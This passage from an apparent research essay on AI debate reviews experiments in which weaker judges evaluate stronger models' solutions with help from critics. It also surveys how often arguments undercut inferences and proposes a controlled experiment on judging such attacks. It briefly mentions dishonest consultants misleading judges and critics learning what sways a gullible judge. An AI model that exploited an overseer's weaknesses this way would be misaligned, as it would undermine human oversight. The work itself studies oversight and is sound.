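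Elasky and colleagues tested AI judges that could see all the information. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic said whether it agreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The accuracy score weighted correct and incorrect solutions equally. Compared with consultancy, the critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points in three of five model pairings, though one of those gains halved under a simpler prompt. It made no difference in the other two.

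In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the unsuccessful ones, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. One judge model worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent of those with one. When it had a critic, it treated the critic's opinion as testimony and summarised it.

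A critic of a computer program can name an input on which the program fails, and the judge can work through that input. This shows that the program is wrong without showing where its author's reasoning failed. Naming such an input is more like reply (b), "She is on holiday", than like an attack on an inference, so success on these tasks doesn't show that judges can assess undercutting attacks.

Elasky and colleagues found that further speeches after the critic's opening added nothing. But when Kenton and colleagues trained models against a deliberately weakened judge, letting the solver answer the critic raised accuracy almost to the level they had reached with the stronger judge and no answer. The difference may be due to training. Elasky and colleagues did not train their models further, whereas a critic trained against a gullible judge can learn what sways it, so the solver needs a chance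 to reply.

### What a quotation can settle

None of these studies separates the effect of attacking a claim or a reason from the effect of attacking an inference. The table shows what each design allowed.

| Study | What debaters could attack | What the judge could check | Nearest approach to the distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Anything | Highlighted quotations from a hidden story | Causes of wrong verdicts |
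| Rahman and colleagues | Anything | Which sources the debaters cited | Counts of persuasion strategies |
| Elasky and colleagues | The solution and the case for it | The whole problem and solution | Whether judges verified the critic's objection |
| Liu and colleagues | The other side's evidence and reasoning, without inventing facts | No text | Planted fallacies that no opponent answers |
| Carro and colleagues | Anything | No text | None |

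The distinction matters most for the designs with quotations. Suppose a debater argues that Clara, a character in the hidden story, is at home because there is light in her window. If the window is actually a neighbour's, the debater can't find a sentence to quote that says it is hers, and the judge is warned by the missing highlight. If the window is hers but she leaves the light on when she goes out, the debater can quote the sentence about the light, and the judge sees a correct highlight even though the argument is bad.

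By checking the quotation, the judge can confirm that there was a light, but not how often the window is lit when Clara is out. The critic may be able to quote another sentence about Clara's habit, which the judge can also check, but the judge must then work out alone that the habit makes the light worthless as evidence. A critic who objects that a red scarf is no reason to think Clara is at home has no sentence to quote in support.

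Michael and colleagues' consultancies show that genuine quotations can mislead a judge. Human consultants who argued for a wrong answer convinced the judge 40 percent of the time, although the judge could see which quotations were genuine. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent helps by quoting what the consultant leaves out. That can repair an incomplete argument, but the experiment doesn't show how often the missing passage undercut an inference and how often it contradicted the answer.

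### How often people undercut

How much a judge's trouble with undercutting matters depends on how common undercutting is. The best counts come from collections of texts in which researchers have marked every attack. In *An Annotated Corpus of Argumentative Microtexts*, Peldszus and Stede (2016) marked up 112 short German texts on questions such as whether shops should open on Sundays. In one example, the writer argues that energy-saving bulbs should come off the market because they contain toxins, "unless they're unbreakable". The exception undercuts the argument because unbreakable bulbs could contain just as much mercury without endangering anyone.

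Of 171 attacks in the corpus, 63 (37 percent) target an inference. The other 108 target a statement, whether reason or claim. The two kinds have different uses. Peldszus (2014), in *Towards segment-based recognition of argumentation structure in short texts*, counted them in nearly the same set of texts, according to whose side each attack was on:

| | Attacks on a statement | Attacks on an inference |
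|---|---|---|
| Objections to the writer's position | 100 | 13 |
| The writer's answers to objections | 12 | 53 |

Writers typically concede that an objection is true and then argue that it doesn't matter. If AI debaters argue the same way, a judge will see undercutting mostly in replies to objections.

These proportions depend on the task. For most of the texts, writers were asked to include at least one objection, which people often leave out. In *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (2016), annotators marked 0.9 percent of 4,922 pairs of statements as attacks of any kind and 18.4 percent as support.

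Recognising the structure takes training. Peldszus measured agreement between annotators on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Three experts, two of whom had written the guidelines, reached 0.83. Twenty-six students, who read the guidelines and annotated the texts in a single 90-minute session, reached 0.38, and only 0.58 on whether a sentence supported or attacked something. The 0.83 and 0.38 cover the whole scheme, including which sentence each attack targets, so they don't measure agreement on undercutting alone. Most judges in debate experiments have had no more training than these students.

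### Whether language models recognise it

*Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) compares how politicians and five language models replied to 97 attacks on a candidate's character from American presidential debates. If a candidate is accused of lacking the stamina to be president, she can rebut the attack by describing her travels, undercut it by saying that the job takes judgement, not stamina, or attack her opponent's character in return. The politicians undercut the attack in 9 percent of their replies. The models did so in 18 percent when they argued as generic debaters and in 7 percent when they played the candidate.

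Two newer models, given definitions and examples, also sorted the replies into the three kinds. Their agreement with a human expert was 0.62 and 0.63 on a scale like Peldszus's. So models can produce undercutting attacks and can usually tell them from other replies. The experiment didn't test whether models can also notice that an argument deserves such an attack when nobody has made one.

Broader tests often can't show whether a model distinguishes between kinds of attack. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), which covers models up to GPT-5.2, treats the task as telling support, attack and neutrality apart. A model could score perfectly on this task without distinguishing "She is on holiday" from "She leaves the light on when she goes out". Finer labels are feasible. For *LPAttack* (2022), two annotators each wrote down the logic of 50 attacks, and a review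 judged 45 of one annotator's descriptions and 43 of the other's correct.

### An experiment to measure the difference

A direct test would give judges pairs of short debates that differ only in where the argument fails. Each debate would use an invented case file, so that neither people nor models could know the answer beforehand. For example, a speaker might argue that Clara is home because her window is lit. In one file, the lit window belongs to a neighbour. In the other, the window is Clara's, but she leaves the light on when she goes out. In each debate, a critic would raise the matching objection and the speaker would answer it.

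The two objections should carry equal weight. As before, a light at Clara's window normally raises the probability that she is in from 50 to 90 percent, and either objection, if correct, should bring it back to 50. (In the first file her own window has to face a courtyard, out of sight, because a dark window would be evidence that she is out.) The judge gives three probabilities, and the correct ones differ:

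| Judge's estimate after a correct objection | "That is not her window." | "She leaves the light on when she goes out." |
|---|---|---|
| The lit window is Clara's | Near 0% | Near 100% |
| Clara is at home | 50% | 50% |
| Clara is at home, supposing the lit window is hers | 90% | 50% |

A judge who lowers the first estimate after hearing about Clara's habit is treating the reason as false, when only the inference from it has been rejected. It is also a mistake to put the second estimate far below 50 percent, because a bad argument for a claim doesn't prove the claim false.

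The flaws must also be equally hard to see, or the result might only show that someone wrote subtler bad inferences than false reasons. The procedure could be:

1. Give a separate group of readers the debates together with the complete files, and ask whether each objection succeeds.
2. Keep only the pairs in which readers do about equally well on both versions.
3. Repeat the check with new readers, because some pairs will have matched by luck. Do the same for each AI model that will serve as a judge.
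4. Run the main experiment with judges who don't have the files, and vary the order of the speakers within every pair.

Half the objections should fail, so that a judge can't succeed by always siding with the critic. Some of the failing objections should be true but irrelevant, such as "The neighbour's window is lit too" or "She leaves the hall light on when she goes out". Otherwise, a judge could succeed just by checking whether each objection is true.

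The main experiment would have three conditions: the judge can check nothing, only the speaker's reason, or every factual statement by either side. Checking the speaker's reason should help with the neighbour's window but not with Clara's habit. If judges in the third condition do equally well on both kinds of flaw, they struggled with inferences because they lacked evidence, and letting critics quote would fix that. If they still do worse on inferences, they can't tell what the evidence implies even when they have all of it, and the debaters would have to argue explicitly about what it implies.

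Such an experiment would have to be larger than most so far. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that checking helps 10 points more with one kind of flaw than with the other, it would need about 780 judgements for each kind of flaw in each condition, or about 4,700 in all. If each person judged twelve short debates, this would take about 390 people, and somewhat more because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.
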